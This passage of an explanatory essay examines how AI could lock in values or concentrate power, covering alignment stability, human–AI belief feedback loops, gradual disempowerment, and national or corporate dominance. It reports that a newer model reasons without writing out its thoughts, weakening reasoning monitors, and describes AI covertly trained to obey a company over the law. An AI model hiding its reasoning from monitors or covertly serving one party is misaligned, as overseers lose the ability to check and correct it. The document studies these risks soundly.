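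None of these experiments tests whether values last for centuries. The closest they come is testing whether values survive another stage of training, and a model could pass that test and still drift over a thousand years of learning. The error rates are also far too high for a million-year institution. By the rule of three, it would take about three million tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million cases, and even then only in situations like those tested. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests would not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

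Failures in today's models are weak evidence that stable AGI is impossible. Competing companies release new models every few months, while a dominant institution could spend decades on a single design and reject every version that failed. Progress on today's models may not carry over to AGI, either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

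Current evidence bears most directly on whether an institution could tell what its AI systems are thinking. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could develop highly transparent AGI. But one source of transparency, the reasoning that models write out, is already weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team has responded by working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which is also the approach Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. If those methods do not keep up with the models, the institution would have no reliable way to check the AI systems that protect it.

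Finnveden and colleagues expect that if developers kept deploying more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems would probably end up ruling the world. People would be better off if they refused to deploy such systems, or if the systems failed while people could still run the economy and the army without them.

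## How values could become fixed without any ruler intending it

The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has founders who choose its goals. Values could also become fixed without anyone choosing them, through the ordinary use of AI by people, companies and governments.

### Three meanings of value lock-in

Writers use "value lock-in" for three different outcomes. A ruler may impose values and use AI to preserve them. A population's values may converge and then stop changing without anyone planning it. Or companies, governments and cultures may drift away from what people want until nobody can steer them back.

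Removing a ruler may free people from imposed values, but there is no ruler to remove when the cause is unplanned convergence or institutional drift. Convergence alone is not enough for lock-in, because people who agree now may all change their minds later. Under institutional drift, values can keep changing. Culture could change faster than ever while people had no influence over it, much as rulers can change while each new regime is still a dictatorship.

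### How people and models could reinforce each other

Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate the models' answers. People absorb some of what the models tell them, then write new text and give new ratings, which developers use to train the next models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop entrenches the beliefs people already hold, reduces the diversity of opinion and may fix false beliefs in place.

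In one formal model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. At every step, the AI pools everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. With *n* people, evidence that travels to the AI and back returns with *n* × λ₁ × λ₂ times its original weight. If this product is 0.9, each piece of evidence counts at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 times, so new measurements eventually outweigh it and everyone approaches the truth. If the product is 1.1, the weight of early evidence grows 117-fold in 50 round trips,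 so random errors in the first measurements outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the truth. Everyone converges on a wrong answer with growing confidence.

The weights needed for lock-in shrink as the group grows. With 100 people, it is enough for both to exceed 0.1, and with a million people, 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual also tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI gave the whole population a combined weight of 1, lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

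The lock-in also lasts only as long as the trust does. If people became more sceptical and the product fell from 1.1 to 0.9, about 45 round trips would cancel the 117-fold growth. The model also concerns a fact that people can check by measurement. A population can't learn that its values are wrong this way, so when applied to values, the model is better at explaining why people converge than why they are mistaken.

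### Evidence for the loop

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all run on the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an expert, summarising the group's opinions and reporting them back. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme. People might behave quite differently, since the agents were copies of one model, were told to regard the summariser as an expert, and received no new evidence.

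To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in the users' own messages, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The hypothesis predicts this if newer versions have learned from more recent human writing.

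These results are suggestive, but the drop on Qiu and colleagues' main measure narrowly missed statistical significance when they followed the most active 1% of users individually. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. People may ask a new version of a chatbot for different things, and the topics they raise with it are a poor guide to what they believe.

The loop also requires models to preserve or strengthen what they pick up. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When the outputs were free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials and otherwise persisted or faded. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent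 answers, and restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that the long-run outcome also depends on whether developers include reference data in training. Companies can therefore weaken the loop by changing how they train models.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant could slow moral change without making people more alike. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants keep a picture of their values. At each step, people's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, at rate *c*, and towards the assistant's picture of them, at rate *a*. The assistant updates its picture at rate *b*. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and one ignores social influence and random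 exploration, people's values end up trailing behind conditions by

(*v*/*c*) × (1 + *a*/*b*).

Without the assistant's influence, the gap would be *v*/*c*. If the assistant pulls on people's values at ten times the rate it updates, the gap is eleven times as large. People's values still change as fast as conditions do, but lag behind them. If the assistant never updates, values change at only *c*/(*a* + *c*) of the speed of conditions, and the gap keeps growing.

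Tomašev and colleagues warn of value lock-in and suggest that assistants should adapt to their users. In this model, however, an assistant that never adapts slows change but doesn't stop it unless people also stop learning from experience. A subtler danger is that people keep trusting an assistant because it agrees with them, even after their shared views no longer match the world around them.

### Whether AI already narrows what people think

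Researchers can measure how strongly a chatbot influences its users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation on the subject moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

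The hidden arguments had little effect, partly because 40% of the people meant to receive them never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbot use quickly changes political opinions, but the study covered one policy over two months, and the lock-in hypothesis concerns many subjects over many years. People who openly seek moral advice may also be easier to influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report effects that persisted after short conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

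Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a flattering chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. Their experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for whatever a person already favoured than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move apart. Where a question had a correct answer, people also became more accurate, so at least some of the convergence came from learning, which is little cause for concern.

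The evidence of narrowing is stronger for ideas than for opinions. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a toy-design task in which 6% of ideas were unique when people used ChatGPT, compared with 100% when they worked alone. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked people to invent metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people thought of a metaphor first and AI helped them explain it. Yet independent judges rated individual writers as more creative when AI had supplied the idea, so each writer has a reason to use AI in the way that makes everyone's work more alike.

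AI editing can also change what people say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues found almost 70% more neutral answers among people who relied heavily on AI to write an essay about money and happiness. Those people chose to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. A second test avoids this problem by using 86 essays that students had written in 2021. Three models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction even when asked to correct only the grammar.

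Other results suggest that AI does not always reduce variety. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two AI agents repeatedly analyse data that 73 human teams had already studied. One agent's methods were as varied as the humans', and the other tried almost three times as many statistical models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that different prompts can make AI-assisted essays more varied instead of less. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that the bot had this effect even when people knew it was AI.

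Narrowing is therefore common but avoidable. It can lose good ideas as well as bad ones. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) finds valuable human ideas in areas that 66 different models rarely cover, so switching to another company's model may not bring those ideas back. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether people who use AI become less able to change their values.

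### Gradual disempowerment

People might keep their varied values and still lose the ability to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a coup, a rebellious AI or any sudden jump in capabilities. Economies, cultures and states now serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. As AI replaces people, the systems stop depending on them, and their votes, complaints and purchases have less influence.

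Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly produce what people want. People can spend because they earn, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Expecting this, people and employers invest less in human skills, so AI replaces workers sooner. In the milder outcome, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

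Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could remove this safeguard by keeping such an ideology going without many human believers. They could also produce and test new variants faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and even models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

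States would adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials and because rival states are adopting it. Citizens could lose their understanding of government as well as their leverage as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might need AI to find out what the law required of them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to learn which policies were possible.

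Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state can't be relied on to rein in the economy, or a healthy culture to rein in the state, because influence between these systems can just as easily do harm. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend entirely on the state instead of on employers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

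In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in it slide towards catastrophe without organising, striking or fighting each other over what to do. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and react, sometimes long before a technology arrives. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, which could slow, split or reverse AI adoption.

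This is a good objection to treating the drift as inevitable. It is less effective against the claim that the drift could become irreversible, because resistance may fail if it comes after people have lost their leverage. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist before then, but not to expect them to succeed.

Another weak point in the scenario is that somebody can still change course at every stage if AI systems do what their owners tell them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who does so alone will lose out to competitors. That makes reversal a coordination problem, which a treaty or shared law might solve. But an authority strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

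### Dependence and lost skills

Even people who agreed to reverse course might no longer be able to do without AI. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this dependence "AI lock-in" in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. They argue that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves individuals, organisations and countries exposed when a service fails or a foreign supplier cuts it off. A hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI would be in serious trouble during even a short outage.

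*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares skills to muscles, which weaken without use, and notes that workers lost skills in earlier technological revolutions too. People may also lose knowledge that AI never had. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes research in which people working with AI lost their "unique knowledge" without noticing.

Suppose a profession stops training people to work without AI, and each year 4% of the people who still have that skill retire. Half of them will be gone after 17 years and four-fifths after 40. Early on, the profession could restore the skill by hiring more trainees, but later it would have to rebuild it from books and recordings, with few people left to teach it. This is a plausible source of hysteresis, because the skill is much harder to recover than to lose. The loss need not be permanent, since people have revived lost crafts before and AI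 could teach the skill. A society that keeps some people in practice, as airlines do when they train pilots for autopilot failures, would find it much easier to go back.

### Could people still overturn a value like the acceptance of slavery?

Most large societies accepted some form of slavery for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil did so in 1888. A value system can therefore last for millennia and still collapse within about a century. Several conditions contributed to this collapse, and AI could strengthen or weaken each one.

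| What helped to end slavery | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Small dissenting groups, such as the Quakers | Assistants steer people towards common or past views | Anyone can develop and translate an unpopular argument |
| Petitions and boycotts of slave-grown sugar | Governments and companies need the public less | Campaigners can organise more cheaply |
| Revolts by enslaved people, as in Haiti and Jamaica | Surveillance and autonomous weapons stop revolts | Victims can document abuses for outsiders |
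| Pressure from countries that had already changed | A few models spread similar values everywhere | People can learn more easily how others live |

An assistant trained mostly on writing from 1700 would probably have told its users that slavery was natural. But its training data would have included the religious arguments that abolitionists later used, and a user could have asked for them. Enslaved people might have lost more from machines that replaced their labour, because they had some leverage while their owners needed their work. Such machines would also have removed a main motive for slavery, so the comparison applies best to other kinds of oppression, such as denying a group political rights.

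In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to argue that chance can shape a society's values for a very long time. He contends that abolition was far from inevitable and owed a great deal to a small group of campaigners. If so, a modern industrial world that still accepted slavery was a real possibility. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. AI could bring this about by preserving whichever values happen to be dominant when it arrives.

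A sceptic can reply that values follow material conditions. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industrial capitalism grew. On this view, chance affects when a value changes but not what it becomes, and a generation's values will not last once conditions change. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) challenged Williams with evidence that the British slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. His evidence supports MacAskill's claim about chance, but not the further claim that values will soon become fixed. Acceptance of slavery was entrenched almost everywhere and still ended, so MacAskill also needs to show that AI would remove the sources of change that ended it.

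The sceptic's view is also somewhat worrying. If elites granted rights partly because they needed workers and soldiers, values could still change after AI removed that need, but they could be pushed in the wrong direction.

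## Whether lock-in could cover the whole world, and how likely it is judged

Foreign pressure helped end slavery in places that might otherwise have kept it longer. Brazil shut down its slave trade with Africa in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. A ruler who had blocked every internal route to change would still face pressure from abroad. A rival state could invade, outgrow the country until its ruler had to give way, or show the country's people a better way to live. Permanent rule therefore seems to require dominance over the whole world, a lasting agreement among the rulers of all the strong states, or a defence that no rival can ever break.

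### Regimes that foreigners ended or saved

Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, and an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003. Such endings are fairly rare. In Geddes and colleagues' data, foreign invasion is one of four causes that together ended 32 autocracies in 4,587 regime-years, or 0.7% a year. If invasions caused a fifth of those endings, the risk from them was about 0.14% a year, and a regime that faced no other danger would last around 700 years on average. A single country could therefore become near-absorbing while it still had rivals, but not fully absorbing, because a rival could still invade.

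Foreign powers have also kept regimes in power. Chinese troops saved North Korea in late 1950, when American-led forces had almost reached the Chinese border. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led the invasion that ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. But a regime that survives this way depends on its patron. The Hungarian and Czechoslovak communist parties gave up their monopoly on power in 1989, after it became clear that Soviet troops would not intervene again. Russia and Iran kept Bashar al-Assad in power through most of Syria's civil war, but in late 2024 neither could spare enough help, and rebels took Damascus in under two weeks.

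### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might come to dominate the world without fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could grow its economy until all others were negligible by comparison. He covers only economics and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. AGI could break this pattern, because a country could turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought uses a simple equation for this:

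Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose country A starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world, trading as a single economy, starts with 40. If *k* is 0.0005, A initially grows at 3% a year and the rest at 2%.

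| Year | A's output | Output of the rest | A's share | A's share if both grew at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 60% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% |

Most of the change comes at the end. By year 30, A's next doubling takes 20 months, and by year 33 it takes two months. Four months later the equation gives infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. Whether A reaches 98% depends on how fast an economy can grow before it runs into physical limits. Forethought thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible with the best possible technology.

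A also needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so if all other countries traded freely, they would outgrow it. But a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the American share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be costly, since no country can make advanced chips on its own. A dominant country might accept the cost if it expected to recover within months, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.

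Copying is a more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had already developed. AI might spread the same way, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. American companies could earn a great deal by having their AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling this help. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, as might an American-led bloc trying to leave authoritarian countries behind.

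A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, predicts that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking and spies would have nobody to recruit. The reader thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could then outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a large exception, since other countries would have a reason to attack a country that was on its way to dominating them.

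An economic lead might not last either. Once the leader had invented nearly everything, its growth would slow and others could catch up. But a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead might stay ahead for good, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this to lock rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

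A country's permanent dominance over others would not make its own rulers permanent. A democracy could outgrow the rest of the world and still change its government every few years. But if a dictator later took over, other countries would no longer have the power to help restore democracy.

### Whether a company could overpower nations

A company might also gain this kind of dominance. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. For the past couple of years, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another, so no single company's systems have been indispensable. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

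Suppose capability can be measured on a scale and doubles at regular intervals. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival would be 1.26 times as capable as that rival if capability doubled every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubled every month.

Cotra describes two ways the leader could use such an advantage. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would have no adequate alternative, and secretly or openly train the AI to put the company's orders first. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a similar scenario, in which a company is powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

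Weapons and robots require factories, which a company would have to build quickly. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion and kept its lead in AI for nine months would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought now finds faster doubling more plausible if AI has already gone through a burst of self-improvement, but still considers the outcome unlikely.

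The company would also need its government not to intervene. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, thinks governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and let the executive branch decide what values the models have. The company would then no longer pose the danger, but a head of government would hold its power.

Keeping several companies at the same level might prevent any one of them from dominating. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and thinks a closer race would leave developers less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to check that companies complied. Requiring the sale of internal models would shrink the leader's advantage, since rivals and governments could buy the same AI. But a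 company with far more chips could still run many more copies of it.

### How widely advanced AI has spread

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a leading company or government to keep AI to itself. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability.

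The lag is longer on some of the abilities that matter most in a conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. Public tests may also understate the lag. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private.

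These delays are short at the current pace of progress, which is good evidence that nobody has a decisive lead today, but they are weaker evidence about a period of much faster progress. In Epoch AI's figures, the average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times faster and open models stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would grow to about 80 points.

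Computing capacity is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to build models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on satellite images of cooling equipment, which indicate the site's power supply, and sales records, which suggest which chips it used. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, so with equally good models it could run roughly 14 times as many agents.

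Two sites can't fully represent two countries, but the gap in chip production is even larger than the gap between the sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia, and do not expect it to catch up by 2030. China also rents capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site.

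Developers can use rented chips only while the owners allow it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes China's closeness to the frontier to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three. These moves are an early version of the effort to stop copying that Forethought's argument depends on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If the gap widens, much of today's dispersion will have depended on the leading country allowing it. If Chinese developers keep up anyway, that will be good evidence that technology spreads even when a leading country tries to stop it.

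### An agreement among rulers

Rulers who could not conquer one another might still agree to keep one another in power. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance. Austria put down a revolution in Naples in 1821, France restored Spain's absolute monarchy in 1823, and Russia helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849.

Such an arrangement could make fragile regimes last much longer. Suppose five autocracies each have a 4.9% chance of falling in a given year, the average since 1946, and the survivors restore any fallen member by the following year unless three or more fall in the same year. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1% a year. The system would then last about 900 years on average, compared with about 20 for each regime alone.

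The risks to different regimes are unlikely to be independent. In 1848, revolutions spread through Paris, Vienna, Berlin and much of Italy within weeks. Allies also have their own interests. Austria had been Russia's ally, but when Russia fought Britain and France in the Crimean War a few years later, Austria sided with Britain and France. Members of a modern alliance of autocrats would also be tempted to put their own interests first, and AI could strengthen that temptation by giving whichever member led in the technology a chance to dominate the others.

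Forethought describes a version of this problem in which 51 of 100 equal parties form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might use AI to make promises that they could not later break. The AGI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be one way to make such promises, but the rulers would have to trust it before it existed.

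### A defence that no rival can break

Nuclear weapons protect some regimes from invasion, and no foreign army has ever conquered a country that had them. But they did not save the Soviet regime, whose leaders could see how much richer the West had become. To make a regime permanent, a defence would have to keep out goods, ideas and examples as well as armies, without stopping the country from functioning. The defence would also have to withstand every weapon invented later.

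AI might weaken defences instead of strengthening them. The Forethought podcast considers whether control of space, including missile interceptors in orbit, could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

An unbreakable defence around one dictatorship would leave the rest of the world free. If every state had such a defence, outsiders could no longer liberate any country, but democracies could still fall from within. If autocrats had also eliminated every way autocracy could end from within, any country that became autocratic would stay autocratic, as in the two-state model. The whole world could then end up locked in without any single ruler dominating it.

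### Published probabilities

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions would hold would get about 12% for this outcome.

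Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company total only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. Cotra's scenario is therefore one of the less likely routes on this view, though an 8% chance of a company's leader controlling the future is still very high.

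nonplus gives wide ranges and states openly that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can keep the estimates consistent with one another, but it can't make them more accurate than the guesses that go into it.

The phrase "controlling the future" implies lasting power, but the 23% estimate does not separate the chance of gaining control from the chance of keeping it. It also includes groups that would rule well or later share their power, and excludes a ruling party of several thousand people, even though such a party might rule badly and never share power.

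The post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability above 50% that stable autocracy is the "default attractor" of the current trajectory, meaning the state that society will move towards if nothing changes its course. This is not a forecast that autocracy will probably win, because people could still change course. In the author's simulation, the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027 under the main assumptions. The author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways.

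Caplan's 2008 chapter gives the clearest estimate of permanence, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, far below 23%. But Caplan estimated a more demanding outcome, did not assume superintelligence, and wrote long before AI could do much office work.

Estimating the chance of seizure separately from the chance of permanence makes the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a small group will use AI to seize a leading state, a 50% chance that such a group would then dominate the world, and a 20% chance that its rule would never end. Together, these estimates imply a 2% chance of permanent world rule. If each true probability is twice as high, the chance is 16%.

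## Statistical warning signs and why they may fail in politics

Estimates of the chance of permanent rule are largely guesswork, so a measurable sign that power was about to become entrenched would be very useful. Ecologists have looked for warning signs of abrupt change in lakes and fisheries. Their main candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. It is attractive because analysts can look for it without knowing where the tipping point is or what is pushing the system towards it.

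### The model behind the signal

Let *x* be a system's distance from its resting point, such as the gap between a government's approval rating and its usual level. Suppose the gap closes at a rate proportional to its size, while random shocks keep reopening it:

dx/dt = −*k*x + shocks

Here *k* is the recovery rate per year. If no further shocks arrive, a share e^(−*k*) of any disturbance remains after a year. This share is also the system's one-year autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. When recovery is slow, new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded, so their effects accumulate. With continuous shocks of strength σ, the variance of *x* (its average squared distance from the resting point) settles at σ²/(2*k*).

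If *k* falls from 1 to 0.2, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82 and variance rises fivefold. A disturbance that used to shrink to 37% of its size in one year now takes five years to do so. *k* reaches zero at the tipping point.

The increase in variance depends on the timing of the shocks. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, assume one shock per interval, which gives a variance of σ²/(1 − *a*²), where *a* is the autocorrelation. With one shock a year, the same fall in *k* raises variance only 2.6-fold. Variance also rises if the shocks get stronger, even if *k* doesn't change. Autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, so it is the better guide to recovery.

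### Evidence from climates and lakes

Scheffer and colleagues' review describes an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the one that covered Antarctica in ice 34 million years ago. Autocorrelation rose before all eight. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells have also confirmed that recovery slows near a tipping point.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the strongest test of these warning signs on a whole ecosystem. The experiment took place in Peter Lake, in the American Midwest, where small plankton-eating fish were dominant. Over two summers, the researchers added 42 largemouth bass, which eat smaller fish, to the 39 adults already there. They measured plankton daily for three summers, and chlorophyll as often as every five minutes. For comparison, they took the same measurements in a neighbouring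 lake, which already had many bass and which they left alone.

In 2009 the variance of chlorophyll in Peter Lake rose well above that of its neighbour, and for several weeks its recovery rate was close to zero. Both signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. The comparison with the neighbouring lake makes weather an unlikely cause.

That lead time is less useful than it sounds, because the change was already under way when the signals appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. Carpenter and colleagues also describe their conditions as ideal, since they changed the lake slowly and sampled it very often. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* notes that such monitoring has to be intense and continuous, which may be impractical for many ecosystems.

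Results from ordinary monitoring are much worse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Even with the data processing that most favored the signals, most indicators did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning model also performed poorly. Combining several species helped a little. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), shallow lakes are the ecosystems where theory gives the most reason to expect slowing down. If the signals are unreliable in lakes, there is little reason to expect them to work better in politics.

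### Missed shifts and false alarms

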